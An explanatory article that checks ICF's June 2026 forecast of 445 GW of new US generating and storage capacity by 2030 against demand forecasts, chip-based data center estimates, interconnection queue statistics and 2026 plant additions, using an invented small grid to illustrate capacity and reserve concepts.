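# ICF's forecast of 445 GW of new US power capacity by 2030, and how to check it

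## What ICF forecast and the terms needed to read it

On 25 June 2026 the consulting firm ICF forecast that the United States will add about 445 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity from 2026 through 2030. Solar farms and batteries make up two-thirds of it. In its report, *Electricity demand growth: How will the grid keep pace?*, ICF compares the new capacity with a rise in electricity demand that it attributes to data centers, industrial expansion and electrification. ICF concluded that the country has little spare capacity today and will still have little in 2030. It found no spare capacity on the two fastest-growing grids, PJM and ERCOT. PJM covers all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., and ERCOT covers most of Texas.

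ICF is based in Reston, Virginia, and works for governments and companies. In its results for 2025, ICF (2026) reported about 9,000 employees and revenue of $1.87 billion. Its energy staff advise utilities and developers and run programs that help utilities' customers use less power.

### The figures

The national totals, the 2026 additions and the growth rates below come from the press release that ICF (2026) issued with the report. The split by technology, the additions after 2026 and the capacity available at peak come from two trade outlets that covered the report, Utility Dive and Windtech International, whose numbers agree.

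| Quantity | ICF's figure |
| --- | --- |
| New capacity, 2026 through 2030 | about 445 GW |
| – solar | 177 GW |
| – battery storage | 120 GW |
| – gas plants that feed the grid | 77 GW |
| – onshore wind | 62 GW |
| – other (the remainder) | about 9 GW |
| Added in 2026 | 68 GW |
| Added in 2027 | 76 GW |
| Added in each year from 2028 to 2030 | about 100 GW |
| Part of the 445 GW available at peak demand | about 191 GW |
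| Excess capacity now | about 26 GW, roughly 3% of total capacity |
| Excess capacity in 2030 | about 20 GW |
| Growth in electricity demand from 2026 | 21% by 2030, 39% by 2035 |
| Growth in peak demand from 2026 | 14% by 2030, 25% by 2035 |

The yearly additions sum to about 444 GW, which is consistent with the 445 GW total. ICF expects more than two-thirds of this capacity to come online in the last three years, at a pace nearly 50% faster than in 2026.

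ICF calls the whole 445 GW "new generation capacity", but that total includes batteries, which store electricity made by other plants and give back slightly less than they took in. Without batteries, the forecast is for about 325 GW of plants that generate power. The 77 GW gas figure covers only front-of-the-meter plants, which feed the public grid. It excludes behind-the-meter turbines, such as those a data center installs on its own site to serve itself. The 445 GW does not subtract the capacity of plants that close over the same five years.

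The growth rates depend on their starting year, which the press release leaves out. Utility Dive gives it as 2026, and the report's web page, ICF's *Electricity demand growth*, uses the same year for its 2035 figures. Measured from 2026, electricity demand grows by about 4.9% a year to 2030 and by about 2.8% a year over the next five years. ICF's 2025 report also forecast a 14% rise in peak demand by 2030, but it measured from 2023, so the two forecasts are different.

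National averages don't show how much demand growth varies by region. ICF expects electricity demand to rise 43% in PJM by 2035, but only about 14% in New York. This is why its analysts emphasize location and timing. T&D World quoted them as writing that the next phase of growth will depend less on how much demand rises than on "whether the power system can deliver".

### Power, energy and capacity on a small grid

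A gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), measures power, the rate at which a plant produces electricity or customers use it at a given moment. A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures energy, the amount produced or used over time. A plant running at 1 GW produces 1 TWh in 1,000 hours, so it would produce 8.76 TWh if it ran for all 8,760 hours of a year.

Utility Dive reported that ICF's analysts put the yearly output of 1 GW of solar at 1 to 3 TWh and that of 1 GW of combined-cycle gas (an efficient type of gas plant that reuses waste heat) at 6 to 8 TWh. Dividing these figures by 8.76 TWh, the output of 1 GW running at full power all year, gives the capacity factor, a plant's average output as a share of its maximum. This is roughly 11% to 34% for solar and 68% to 91% for combined-cycle gas. A gigawatt of combined-cycle gas therefore produces several times as much energy as a gigawatt of solar. The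 445 GW figure hides this difference because it adds up gigawatts across technologies.

The remaining terms are easiest to see on an invented grid. Suppose its customers use 6 GW on average, or about 53 TWh over the year, and 10 GW on the hottest evening in July. That 10 GW is the peak demand. The grid has three kinds of resource, with made-up but not outlandish values:

| Resource | Installed capacity | Accredited capacity |
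| --- | --- | --- |
| Gas | 12 GW | 10 GW |
| Solar | 5 GW | 1 GW |
| Batteries | 2 GW | 1 GW |
| Total | 19 GW | 12 GW |

Installed capacity, also called nameplate capacity, is the most a resource can deliver under its rated conditions. Accredited capacity is the part of it that planners count on when the grid is most at risk of running short. On a July evening the sun is low, a battery may run down before the heat breaks, and a few gas plants will be out of order, so solar, batteries and gas all have less accredited capacity than installed capacity. Planners usually accredit resources by effective load carrying capability (ELCC), which credits a resource with the extra demand it lets the grid serve at the same reliability.

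Planners then compare accredited capacity with peak demand. The invented grid has 12 GW against a peak of 10 GW, so its reserve margin is 2 GW, or 20% of peak demand. Using installed capacity would give a margin of 90%, but that includes capacity that may not be available on the July evening. Planners need a reserve because forecasts can be wrong and plants can fail. Batra, Harris and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Rising current*, ICF's previous report on the subject, that planners generally consider a 15% margin healthy. To meet that margin, the invented grid would need 11.5 GW of accredited capacity. The remaining 0.5 GW, about 4% of the accredited total, is its excess capacity.

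ICF's 26 GW is excess capacity, meaning what remains after the grid has covered peak demand and the required reserve, which ICF calls "minimum resource adequacy requirements". The 3% is therefore in addition to the required reserve. A reserve margin of only 3% would be an emergency. With exactly 11.5 GW, the invented grid would have zero excess capacity but no shortage, because it would still hold its whole reserve. But it could not take on a new customer without cutting into that reserve.

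Suppose such a customer, a data center that draws 0.5 GW day and night, connects anyway. The 0.5 GW of excess capacity isn't enough, because the 15% reserve grows with peak demand. The peak rises to 10.5 GW and the requirement to 12.075 GW, which leaves the grid 75 MW short. Every new gigawatt of peak demand uses up 1.15 GW of capacity, so the grid could have accepted at most about 435 MW. At the same 15%, ICF's 26 GW would support about 23 GW of new demand at peak, and only if the demand appeared where the capacity is.

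The data center example also shows why ICF forecasts that electricity demand will grow faster than peak demand. The data center raises peak demand by 5% (0.5 GW on top of 10 GW) but yearly use by about 8% (4.4 TWh on top of 53 TWh), because it keeps running on mild nights when other customers use little. Batra and colleagues gave the same reason for the gap in their forecast, saying that most of the new demand comes from data centers and industrial sites that are always on.

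The grid could close the 75 MW gap by building more solar. If new panels earn the same credit as the old ones, 1 GW of them adds 0.2 GW of accredited capacity, which is more than enough here. A headline about "1 GW of new capacity" would still overstate the help at peak fivefold. In ICF's national forecast, a larger share of the new capacity counts at peak, 191 GW of the 445 GW, or 43%. The cushion still falls from 26 GW to 20 GW by 2030, so ICF must expect higher peaks, the reserves that go with them and plant closures to use up all of the 191 GW and 6 GW more.

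Windtech International wrongly attributes the drop from 445 to 191 GW to "differing capacity factors". A capacity factor averages a plant's output over a whole year, so it doesn't show how much the plant delivers at the peak. A gas plant that runs only on the worst days of summer may have a capacity factor of 5% and still deliver nearly its full power at the peak. A solar farm with a capacity factor of 30% may deliver almost nothing after sunset. Batra and colleagues counted existing plants at their ELCC, starting from the grid operators' values and adding ICF's view of how those values will change.

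### Who runs the grid and who watches it

A grid operator runs a region's transmission network and power markets without owning the plants. It decides minute by minute which plants produce, forecasts peak demand and works out how much reserve the region needs. It also studies proposed projects before they connect, and the list of projects waiting to connect is called the interconnection queue. PJM, ERCOT, MISO (in the middle of the country) and NYISO (in New York) are grid operators. Most of the Southeast has no grid operator, and large utilities there plan and run their own systems.

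Very large electricity customers, such as some data centers and factories, also need a connection study. The industry calls them large loads, and ICF's analysts wrote that some are already waiting because the infrastructure to serve them reliably does not exist yet.

In much of PJM's territory, nobody has the job of ordering new power plants. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, which oversees the state's electricity delivery companies, said in September 2026 that a state law made those companies separate generation from delivery, and that Pennsylvania has since relied on PJM's markets. PJM's main tool for securing future supply is a capacity auction, in which it pays suppliers to be available in a later year. Bidders include firms that offer demand response, in which customers agree to use less power when supply is tight.

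Three national bodies matter for checking ICF's numbers:

- The Energy Information Administration (EIA) is the statistical agency of the federal Department of Energy. It collects reports from plant owners on what they have opened and what they plan to open or close, and it publishes forecasts of its own. For 2026 it expected 86 GW of new capacity, as PV Tech reported, which is 18 GW more than ICF does.
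- The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a nonprofit that writes and enforces reliability standards and publishes regular assessments of which regions could run short of power.
- The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, including PJM's. Most of ERCOT's business lies outside its authority, and the Texas utility commission oversees that market. FERC also receives annual planning reports from utilities, which, as Utility Dive noted in its coverage of ICF's 2025 forecast, other forecasters use as raw material.

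NERC's and ICF's findings can seem contradictory because the two organizations asked different questions. Larson (2026), in *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question*, reported that NERC's assessment for summer 2026 put no region at high risk, a few days after ICF had announced that two of the largest grids had no capacity to spare. NERC asked whether existing plants could meet this summer's demand, and ICF asked whether any capacity would be left for new customers after the reserve. The findings can both be right, because a grid with its full reserve and nothing beyond it could meet this summer's demand but would have no capacity for new customers.

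### Two versions of the claim about PJM and ERCOT

ICF's statement about PJM and ERCOT exists in two versions with different meanings. ICF wrote in its press release that the two grids "have no excess generating capacity available to reliably support additional demand growth", using the present tense but giving no date. Windtech International took this to describe the situation today and added the word "currently".

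Utility Dive, also citing the report, wrote that PJM and ERCOT have no spare capacity to support demand growth "beyond next year", which from June 2026 means beyond 2027. On this version, they may have enough spare capacity for the growth expected through 2027, but not for further growth from 2028. The same article quotes a less precise statement from ICF's analysts that high-growth regions have "already little or no extra capacity", which falls somewhere between the two versions.

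The test of ICF's claim depends on which date it meant. If ICF meant today, a clear surplus over the required reserve in either grid in 2026 would refute the claim. If it meant after 2027, the test would instead be whether plants due by 2028 can cover the peak that the grid operators forecast for that year. A charitable reading combines the two dates. Both grids may have a little excess capacity now that customers already due to connect will use up by the end of 2027, leaving none for anyone who applies now. ICF's earlier work suggests the later date, at least for PJM, since Batra and colleagues expected supply to tighten in ERCOT in 2026 and in PJM only by 2028.

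Utility Dive adds a milder warning, that the Southeast and New York could face similar limits in a few years.

### ICF's commercial interest

ICF sells services to companies facing the problem it describes. In the press release, it lists utilities, developers, federal agencies and state energy offices among those it works with, and cites "hundreds" of active demand-side management programs across North America. Demand-side management means meeting demand by changing how customers use power, such as through rebates for efficient appliances or payments for letting a utility draw on a home battery.

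ICF (2026) reported revenue of $474.5 million for the second quarter of 2026, of which $166.0 million came from commercial clients. Energy made up 87.1% of commercial revenue, and about 82% of that energy revenue came from utility programs for efficiency, flexible demand, electrification and battery storage. These programs therefore brought in about $119 million, a quarter of ICF's total revenue. Commercial energy advice, the work closest to the forecast, brought in about $18 million.

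ICF is also growing through these programs. Its total revenue fell 7.3% in 2025 as the federal government cut contracts, but revenue from commercial energy clients rose 24%. Washington Technology's *How ICF views its return to federal growth* (2026) called commercial energy the main source of growth outside government work and linked it to utilities' efforts to keep up with data centers. John Wasson, ICF's chief executive, told investors in February that efficiency and flexible demand are critical for utilities facing rising electricity demand.

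According to Utility Dive, ICF's June report named demand-side management and grid-enhancing technologies as two key tools for the years before new plants and lines are ready. Grid-enhancing technologies are devices and software that let existing lines carry more electricity. Demand-side management is ICF's largest line of energy business. In the 2025 report, Batra and colleagues also recommended demand-side programs and linked to the page where ICF sells them.

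ICF's commercial interest does not make the forecast wrong, and it does not push every number in the same direction. A firm that wanted only to alarm utilities would have little reason to predict 445 GW of new capacity, and developers who pay for market advice would soon notice if the advice were poor. The interest matters most for ICF's claims that fast-growing grids have no spare capacity now and that demand-side programs can fill much of the gap. For those claims, figures from grid operators and federal agencies deserve more weight than ICF's.

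## Checking the demand forecast

ICF's conclusion is sensitive to its demand forecast. The 20 GW of excess capacity that it expects in 2030 would cover about 17 GW of extra peak demand at a 15% reserve. The consulting firm Grid Strategies adds up utilities' forecasts each year. Its latest report, *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), puts the national summer peak at 829 GW in 2025. On that base, the 14% rise that ICF forecasts from 2026 to 2030 is roughly 120 GW. Growth a seventh higher than that would eliminate the excess, while growth a seventh lower would nearly double it.

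### From customer requests to a forecast

Planners begin with a base forecast for homes, shops and ordinary businesses. Their statistical methods work well for this demand, since they have decades of records showing how it responds to weather, population and the economy. Those methods fail for many large loads. Wilson and Meyer (2025), in *Forecasting for Large Loads*, attribute this to the lack of historical data on the new facilities and to how fast the technology inside them changes.

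Large data centers make demand harder to predict because a single developer's decision can change a utility's whole forecast. The average operating data center in the United States draws 30 to 60 MW, according to Wilson and colleagues, but the average proposed one grew from 150 MW to 300 MW between 2023 and 2024, and some campuses would draw more than 1 GW. Planners therefore handle large loads separately, starting from the service requests customers have filed.

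The requests add up to far more than the eventual demand. A developer may ask several utilities for power and build with only one of them. Projects lose their financing or open late, and a finished data center can take years to fill with computers. Many customers also reserve more power than they use. Georgia Power's forecasting model allows for customers who choose another utility, never finish their projects, or use less power than they announced. Many other utilities weight requests using professional judgment or past experience.

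The invented grid from the previous section, with its 10 GW peak, can show how the deductions work. Suppose it receives requests for another 10 GW of service by 2030. The percentages below are also made up.

| Step | Deduction | Left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests received | – | 10 GW |
| Projects that go to another utility | 30% | 7 GW |
| Projects that nobody finishes | 40% | 4.2 GW |
| Capacity not yet connected or not yet filled in 2030 | 25% | 3.2 GW |
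| Power reserved but not used at the peak | 30% | 2.2 GW |

If the base forecast rises to 10.2 GW by 2030, the expected peak is 12.4 GW, or 24% above today's. If each of the four deductions is ten percentage points smaller, the large loads come to 3.8 GW instead of 2.2 GW, and the grid's peak grows by 40%. The difference is this large because the four changes, none of which looks extreme, multiply together.

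Duplicates are the hardest to remove, because each utility sees only its own requests. If two utilities each give the same project a 60% chance of arriving, it counts 1.2 times in the national total. Stricter terms for customers should help, because they make speculative requests expensive, although utilities adopt them mainly to protect other customers from paying for unused equipment. In Virginia, Dominion proposed collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt for large customers, with some exemptions, so a developer that asked for 1 GW in two places on those terms would have to put up $3 billion. PJM lowered its near-term forecast in January 2026, and the American Public Power Association listed better vetting of large-load requests among the reasons.

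### ICF's forecasts at annual rates

ICF has repeatedly raised its forecast, each time from a new starting year, so the table converts the headline percentages to compound annual rates. The first row is the early-2023 national forecast that Batra and colleagues used for comparison. The 2024 figures come from Utility Dive.

| Forecast | Electricity demand | Per year | Peak demand | Per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
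| Early 2023, to 2030 | – | 1.3% | – | – |
| ICF, September 2024, for 2024–2028 | 9% | 2.2% | 5% | 1.2% |
| ICF, 2025, for 2023–2030 | 25% | 3.2% | 14% | 1.9% |
| ICF, June 2026, for 2026–2030 | 21% | 4.9% | 14% | 3.3% |
| ICF, June 2026, for 2030–2035 | 15% | 2.8% | 10% | 1.9% |

Most of the jump from 3.2% to 4.9% comes from the change of starting year. The 2025 forecast's average included the slow growth of 2024 to 2026, which the 2026 forecast leaves out. Suppose electricity demand grew by about 1% in 2024, 2.4% in 2025 and 2.2% in 2026, which is close to the available estimates. Demand in 2026 is then 5.7% above its 2023 level, and the 2025 forecast implied growth of about 4.3% a year from 2026 to 2030. On the same assumptions, the new forecast puts demand in 2030 only about 2% higher than the old one did.

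The same correction works for peak demand. Wilson and colleagues' totals imply that the national peak has grown by about 1% a year since 2022. If so, ICF's 2025 forecast implied growth of about 2.6% a year from 2026, compared with 3.3% in its current forecast, and the expected peak in 2030 has risen by about 3%. ICF revised its forecast sharply between 2023 and 2025. Since then, its expected 2030 demand has stayed mostly the same, while the time left to reach it has shrunk.

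### Why electricity use grows faster than the peak

The data center on the invented grid raised yearly use by a larger percentage than it raised the peak because it ran day and night. A customer's load factor, its average use divided by its highest use, measures how steadily it uses power. The load factor for the US system is about 60%. Wilson and colleagues cite 82% for large data centers in Dominion's Virginia territory in 2024, and Duke Energy plans for 80% from new large loads.

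A data center that runs day and night can still have unsteady demand. Training an AI model can make demand swing within seconds, and one 450 MW site dropped to 7 MW in 36 seconds. These swings are a problem for grid operators but barely affect a yearly average.

The load factor a forecaster assumed for new demand equals the system's load factor multiplied by the growth rate of electricity use and divided by the growth rate of peak demand. For ICF's forecast, that is 60% × 21 ÷ 14, or 90%. Wilson and colleagues added up utilities' forecasts, and the totals imply 96%. They suspect that some utilities assume load factors as high as 100% for large loads, which they call unrealistic.

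ICF's energy forecast may be slightly high for its peak forecast. If all new demand had a load factor of 80%, a 14% rise in peak demand would go with a rise of about 19% in electricity use, but ICF forecasts 21%. The implied load factor of new demand can exceed 80%. In New York it is 150%, because electric heating raises demand in winter without raising the summer peak. But ICF attributes much of the national growth to data centers, so heating may not explain the national figure. The discrepancy matters little for how much capacity is needed, which depends on the peak.

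### Forecasts that share the same sources

Several national forecasts show rapid growth, but some of them repeat the same numbers.

| Forecast | Period | Electricity use, per year | Peak demand, per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICF, June 2026 | 2026–2030 | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| Utilities' forecasts added up by Grid Strategies, November 2025 | 2025–2030 | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| The same, with less data center growth | 2025–2030 | – | 3.2% |
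| EIA's 2025 annual outlook, high-growth case | 2023–2030 | 1.6% | – |
| EIA, October 2026 | 2026 | 2.2% | – |
| EIA, October 2026 | 2027 | 1.6% | – |

Grid Strategies' *Load Growth Forecast Reports* draw mainly on FERC Form 714, the annual filing in which utilities and grid operators give their own forecasts. In 2025 Batra and colleagues listed ICF's sources as grid operators' forecasts, utilities' resource plans, a NERC dataset and ICF's own work. NERC collects its demand figures from the utilities and grid operators. So when ICF, NERC and Grid Strategies agree, they are largely repeating the same estimates, and an inflated request that a utility's planners don't catch can end up in all three forecasts.

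A few regions also dominate the totals. ERCOT's forecast accounts for about a third of the 166 GW of peak growth that Wilson and colleagues counted for 2025 to 2030, so an error in the Texas forecast would distort every national figure built from utility forecasts.

ICF seems to have discounted the utilities' forecasts already, so criticism of those forecasts applies only partly to its own. ICF expects electricity use to rise by about 24% from 2025 to 2030, compared with 32% in the utilities' total. The utilities expect peak demand to rise by 20%, while ICF expects 15% to 18%, depending on how much peak demand grew in 2026. That is close to what Wilson and colleagues get after removing the data center growth they consider doubtful.

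EIA's annual outlook for 2025 is more independent. It projected that electricity demand would rise only 12% from 2023 to 2030, even in a case with high economic growth. Batra and colleagues, who forecast 25%, attributed the gap to EIA not including the latest forecasts from PJM, ERCOT, MISO and part of the Southeast. That omission makes EIA's outlook more useful for checking those regional forecasts, though Batra and colleagues considered it a weakness because newer information was available.

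EIA's short-term outlook appears monthly and covers at most the next two years. Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026), an October summary of the outlook, gives consumption growth of 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027. EIA's latest *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), from 10 November, has power generation growing by 2.7% in 2026 and 1.2% in 2027. Generation and consumption differ slightly because some electricity is lost on the way to customers and some crosses the border.

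Even EIA's high case stays below ICF's average growth rate. In February 2026 EIA modeled a scenario in which demand grew 50% faster than its baseline in regions with many data centers and one percentage point faster elsewhere. Baseline growth for 2027 was about 2.4%, so the scenario implies roughly 3.5% to 4% for the country. Both forecasts could still be right, since EIA's ends in 2027, but growth would have to accelerate sharply from 2028 to match ICF's.

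### A check that starts from AI chips

Analysts can estimate data center demand without asking a utility. They estimate how many AI chips manufacturers will ship and how many of those will go to American sites, then multiply by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and cooling. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, a million of them need 1.5 GW. A developer who files the same request with four utilities doesn't affect the result, because each chip can only go into one building.

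The research firm BNEF published such an estimate in July 2026. Walton (2026), in *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*, reported a base case of about 118 GW in 2030 and 207 GW in 2033. The investment bank TD Cowen had made an earlier chip-based estimate in mid-2024, of 65 GW of new demand by 2030.

BNEF's 118 GW is the total for all data centers, while TD Cowen's 65 GW and the utilities' 90 GW are increases. Comparing them requires knowing how much power data centers drew in 2025. BNEF's figure matches the utilities' if data centers drew about 28 GW that year, and TD Cowen's if they drew about 53 GW.

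ICF's forecast passes this check for 2030. Wilson and colleagues attribute about 55% of the growth in the utilities' forecasts to data centers. The same share of ICF's 120 GW would be 66 GW, and BNEF's model allows for that much data center growth even from a fairly high starting level.

The ICF and BNEF forecasts diverge after 2030. BNEF expects data centers to add 89 GW from 2030 to 2033. ICF expects the national peak, which covers every kind of customer, to rise by about 93 GW from 2030 to 2035. Unless data centers supply much of their own power, ICF's figures for the later years look too low compared with BNEF's.

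Chip-based forecasts have problems too. Companies may send more chips abroad than the analysts assume, and data centers rarely draw their full rated power all at once. The analysts may also assume that every chip will be installed in a building with electricity, which is the point in question.

### The case that the forecasts are too high

The best numerical evidence of overstatement comes from Grid Strategies. The utilities' forecasts contain roughly 90 GW of data center growth by 2030. Wilson and colleagues compared this with TD Cowen's estimate of 65 GW and with a count by Cleanview, a firm that tracks individual projects, of about 60 GW due to open before the end of the decade. They concluded that the utilities had overstated growth by about 25 GW, which would lower the rise in the national peak from 166 GW to 141 GW. However, Cleanview may not track every project, TD Cowen's estimate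 is more than two years old, and BNEF's newer model allows for a higher figure.

Public opposition has since become a real limit on data centers. Gearino (2026), in *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition*, listed community acceptance, energy supply and business fundamentals among the serious challenges facing AI companies. In the largest step so far, the governor of Texas announced a pause on new data centers on 3 August 2026. Oil & Gas Watch's *AI demand expected to drive U.S. power use to record highs* (2026) reported that EIA trimmed its Texas forecast for 2027 as a result. A month later, the September issue of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) again lowered expected 2027 electricity sales in Texas and its neighboring states, from 829 to 790 TWh. The 39 TWh cut equals the annual use of about 5.6 GW of data centers at an 80% load factor. EIA still expected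 that region to add more demand than any other.

Efficiency gains have made demand forecasts wrong before. Electricity use grew by 2.4% a year in the 1990s, 0.8% in the 2000s and 0.2% in the 2010s, and Wilson and colleagues associate those decades with compact fluorescent and LED bulbs. The comparison is less apt for AI, because companies that can run AI more cheaply may well run more of it, whereas households did not install five times as many lamps when bulbs became efficient. As long as companies buy every chip they can get, power demand depends on how many watts each chip draws, so getting more computation out of each watt doesn't reduce it.

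Some of the demand may also be real but never reach the grid. Wilson and colleagues cite figures from the research firm Wood Mackenzie showing that only 9% of planned data centers include their own generation, but these account for a third of planned capacity. The western utility PacifiCorp has stopped including new data centers in its forecast because it expects them to bring their own supply. If many data centers elsewhere do the same, forecasts of demand on the grid could be too high even if forecasts of AI's electricity use are right.

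### The case that the forecasts are too low

Utilities raised their forecast of peak growth over the next five years from 24 GW in 2022 to 38 GW in 2023, 64 GW in 2024 and 166 GW in 2025. Private analysts have also raised their forecasts. TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026) reports that one research firm raised its forecast for 2035 to 194 GW in July. That was 83% higher than its December forecast, which was therefore about 106 GW.

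Bank of America's analysts also project that data center demand will exceed utilities' planned capacity additions by more than 100 GW through 2030 (Wilden, 2026, *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans*). They expect data centers to rely more on their own gas generators and batteries as a result, so the public grid would have to fill only part of this gap.

These revisions are weaker evidence than they seem, because they record what forecasters and developers came to believe, and analysts who read the same announcements tend to change their minds together. Evidence about demand itself is scarcer, though it points the same way. In 2022 utilities expected the national peak to rise by 18 GW by 2025. Wilson and colleagues put the rise at 25 GW, more than a third higher, although their 2025 figure is itself a forecast made that year. Even so, a 25 GW rise is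 only about 1% a year, less than a third of the pace ICF now expects.

### Demand in 2026 against the forecasts

Demand in 2026 has grown faster than EIA expected at the start of the year. In January, EIA forecast that consumption would rise by 1% in 2026 and 3% in 2027, according to w.media's *Data centers drive US electricity demand to new record* (2026). Its February forecast, reported in Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026), was 4,268 TWh for 2026 and 4,372 TWh for 2027, or growth of 1.7% and 2.4%. Between January and October, EIA's growth estimate for 2026 more than doubled to 2.2%, while its estimate for 2027 fell by almost half.

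Weather explains part of the 2026 result. EIA attributes the growth in generation to commercial demand and a hot summer, and the growth caused by heat is not evidence of data center demand. In Texas, weekly average peaks stayed above the 2023 record for more than six weeks from late July, according to *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (DiGangi, 2026). The lower number for 2027 may partly reflect a return to ordinary weather.

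The commercial sector is a better check because EIA counts data centers in it. Enerdata puts commercial demand growth at 2.9% in 2025 and 3.7% in 2026. The 2026 increase is roughly 54 TWh, including offices, shops and their air conditioning. ICF's forecast requires about 225 TWh of new demand a year on average from 2027 through 2030. If data centers account for 55% of that, they must add about 124 TWh a year, more than twice what the whole commercial sector added in 2026.

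In late 2025, Wilson and colleagues counted 16 data centers of a gigawatt or more, with a combined demand of nearly 30 GW, due to open in 2026 and 2027. Nearly all had their first permits, and about half were under construction. At a load factor of 80%, they would use about 210 TWh a year. EIA expects total US electricity consumption to rise by only about 160 TWh over those two years, so it must be assuming that many of these sites will open late or take time to reach full demand.

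ICF's forecast could still hold with some delays, since sites that slip from 2027 to 2029 still count by 2030. But consumption would then have to grow faster in the remaining years. If it grows by 1.6% in 2027, as EIA expects, it must grow by about 6% in each of the following three years to reach ICF's level for 2030. The United States last sustained growth that fast in the 1960s, when electricity use rose by 7.4% a year.

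## Checking whether the plants will be built on time

Like its demand forecast, ICF's supply forecast grows moderately through 2027 and jumps after that. The most capacity developers have added in a single year is 58 GW, in 2002, according to EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity* (2025), and 57 GW of that was gas-fired. All five years of ICF's forecast would exceed that record, from 68 GW in 2026 to about 100 GW a year starting in 2028.

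### From application to operation

To connect a plant, a developer finds a site, then submits a request and a deposit to the grid operator or, where there is none, the local utility. Engineers run a system impact study, which models what the plant would do to nearby lines and equipment. They then design and price the necessary upgrades in a facilities study. If the developer accepts the bill, the parties sign an interconnection agreement. Most lenders wait for that agreement, because until then the cost and date of the connection are uncertain. Construction takes a year or two for a typical solar farm or battery and about three years for a combined-cycle gas plant.

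PJM's statistics show how long the studies take and how many projects drop out during them. PJM studied one group of projects, Transition Cycle 1, together in three rounds starting in January 2024 (PJM, 2026).

| Round of system impact studies | Projects studied | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 306 | 120 days |
| Second | 216 | 183 days |
| Third | 130 | 152 days |

Only 42% of the projects in the first round lasted to the third. Many left after the decision points between rounds, when developers see new cost estimates and have to commit more money to stay. In the six months after the first decision point, 67 projects withdrew, and 83 did after the second. The projects that withdrew had spent an average of 536 days in the cycle. Once developers had signed agreements, from late December 2025, only seven projects withdrew by the end of June. Six months is too short to show how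 many of the rest will find financing and get built.

The cycle took 23 months from the first study to the agreements. At that speed, a project that entered its first study today would sign its agreement in late 2028 and have about two years left to raise money, order equipment and build before the end of 2030. A solar farm could be finished in that time, but a large gas plant probably could not. Most of ICF's 445 GW must therefore come from projects already in a queue.

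Most projects fail somewhere between application and operation. *Queued Up* (2025), Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's standard annual study of the queues, reports that about 19% of the projects that applied from 2000 through 2018, with 14% of the proposed capacity, were running by the end of 2023. Completion rates ranged from 12% in California and 13% in the Southeast to 30% in Texas and 31% in New England. A typical project that opened in 2023 had applied about five years earlier.

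The queues have since shrunk. Developers withdrew more than 750 GW of requests in 2025, according to the American Public Power Association's report on the laboratory's newest edition, which suggests that tighter rules and market conditions both contributed. In *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW*, S&P Global's Adam Wilson (2026) counted more than 1,800 GW of withdrawals, mostly renewables and batteries, among projects that had joined a queue in 2020 or later.

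Most of the 750 GW of withdrawn projects would probably never have been built, so their withdrawal does not rule out the forecast of 445 GW. Under the old rules, a developer could cheaply hold several places in line and keep the best one. If the withdrawals removed mainly those spare places, almost as many plants will eventually open, and the remaining projects will get their studies sooner. Regulators are also still working on the delays. FERC approved faster studies for MISO in November 2026, and Howland (2026), in *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*, reported that about 125 GW of projects would otherwise have waited longer.

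Signed agreements are a better guide than applications. Developers signed agreements for 75 GW in 2024, a third more than in 2023, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in PV Tech's *US grid reforms have boosted project agreement rates*. Even if every project gets built, 75 GW of agreements a year can't sustain 100 GW of construction a year. Another rise of a third would have brought the 2025 total to 100 GW, which would be enough only if no projects failed. Unbuilt projects with older agreements can fill some of the gap, but only for a year or two.

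### Firm builds and modeled builds

To decide which of these projects are likely to be built, forecasters usually start with firm builds, a category that Batra and colleagues also used in ICF's 2025 report. These are projects far enough along that the forecaster assumes they will be completed, usually because they have a signed agreement, closed financing or work on the site. A computer model then adds other plants that it calculates would be profitable for developers or needed by the grid.

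The split affects how to read the later years. ICF's Integrated Planning Model, which the Environmental Protection Agency has used for decades, picks the cheapest set of plants that meets demand plus a required reserve. If ICF used it for the June forecast, some of the 445 GW is capacity that the grid will need by 2030 but that no developer has yet committed to building. The forecast that the country will still have a small surplus in 2030 would then follow partly from the model's reserve requirement. ICF could settle this by publishing the firm share of each year's additions.

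Plans that owners report to EIA give a rough idea of that share for batteries. EIA's *Battery storage capacity averaged 70% growth over the last three years* (2026) reports that operators had added 8.3 GW in the first half of 2026 and planned 14 GW more by December, 26 GW in 2027 and 14 GW in 2028. That comes to about 62 GW, or half of the 120 GW ICF expects by 2030. Batteries are quick to build, so many owners have yet to report projects for 2028, and the lower figure for that year does not mean developers expect a slump.

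### 2026 so far

ICF's forecast of 68 GW for 2026 lies between the 53 GW developers added in 2025 and the 86 GW they planned for 2026 at the start of the year. The table compares that plan, which EIA published in February, with the plants that opened from January through June. The data on opened plants come from EIA's plant list, as Climate Solutions News' *Solar and Batteries Dominate the 368 US Power Plants Built This Year* (2026) summarized it. The wind figure also includes about 0.8 GW for Vineyard Wind, an offshore project near Massachusetts.

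| | Planned for 2026 | Opened January–June | Left for July–December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solar | 43.4 GW | 11.5 GW | 31.9 GW |
| Batteries | 24.3 GW | 8.2 GW | 16.1 GW |
| Wind | 11.8 GW | 6.3 GW | 5.5 GW |
| Gas | 6.3 GW | 2.7 GW | 3.6 GW |
| Total | about 86 GW | 28.7 GW | about 57 GW |

Developers will almost certainly miss the 86 GW. To reach it, they would have to add more capacity in six months than they did in all of 2025, including more solar than the full-year record of 30.8 GW, set in 2024.

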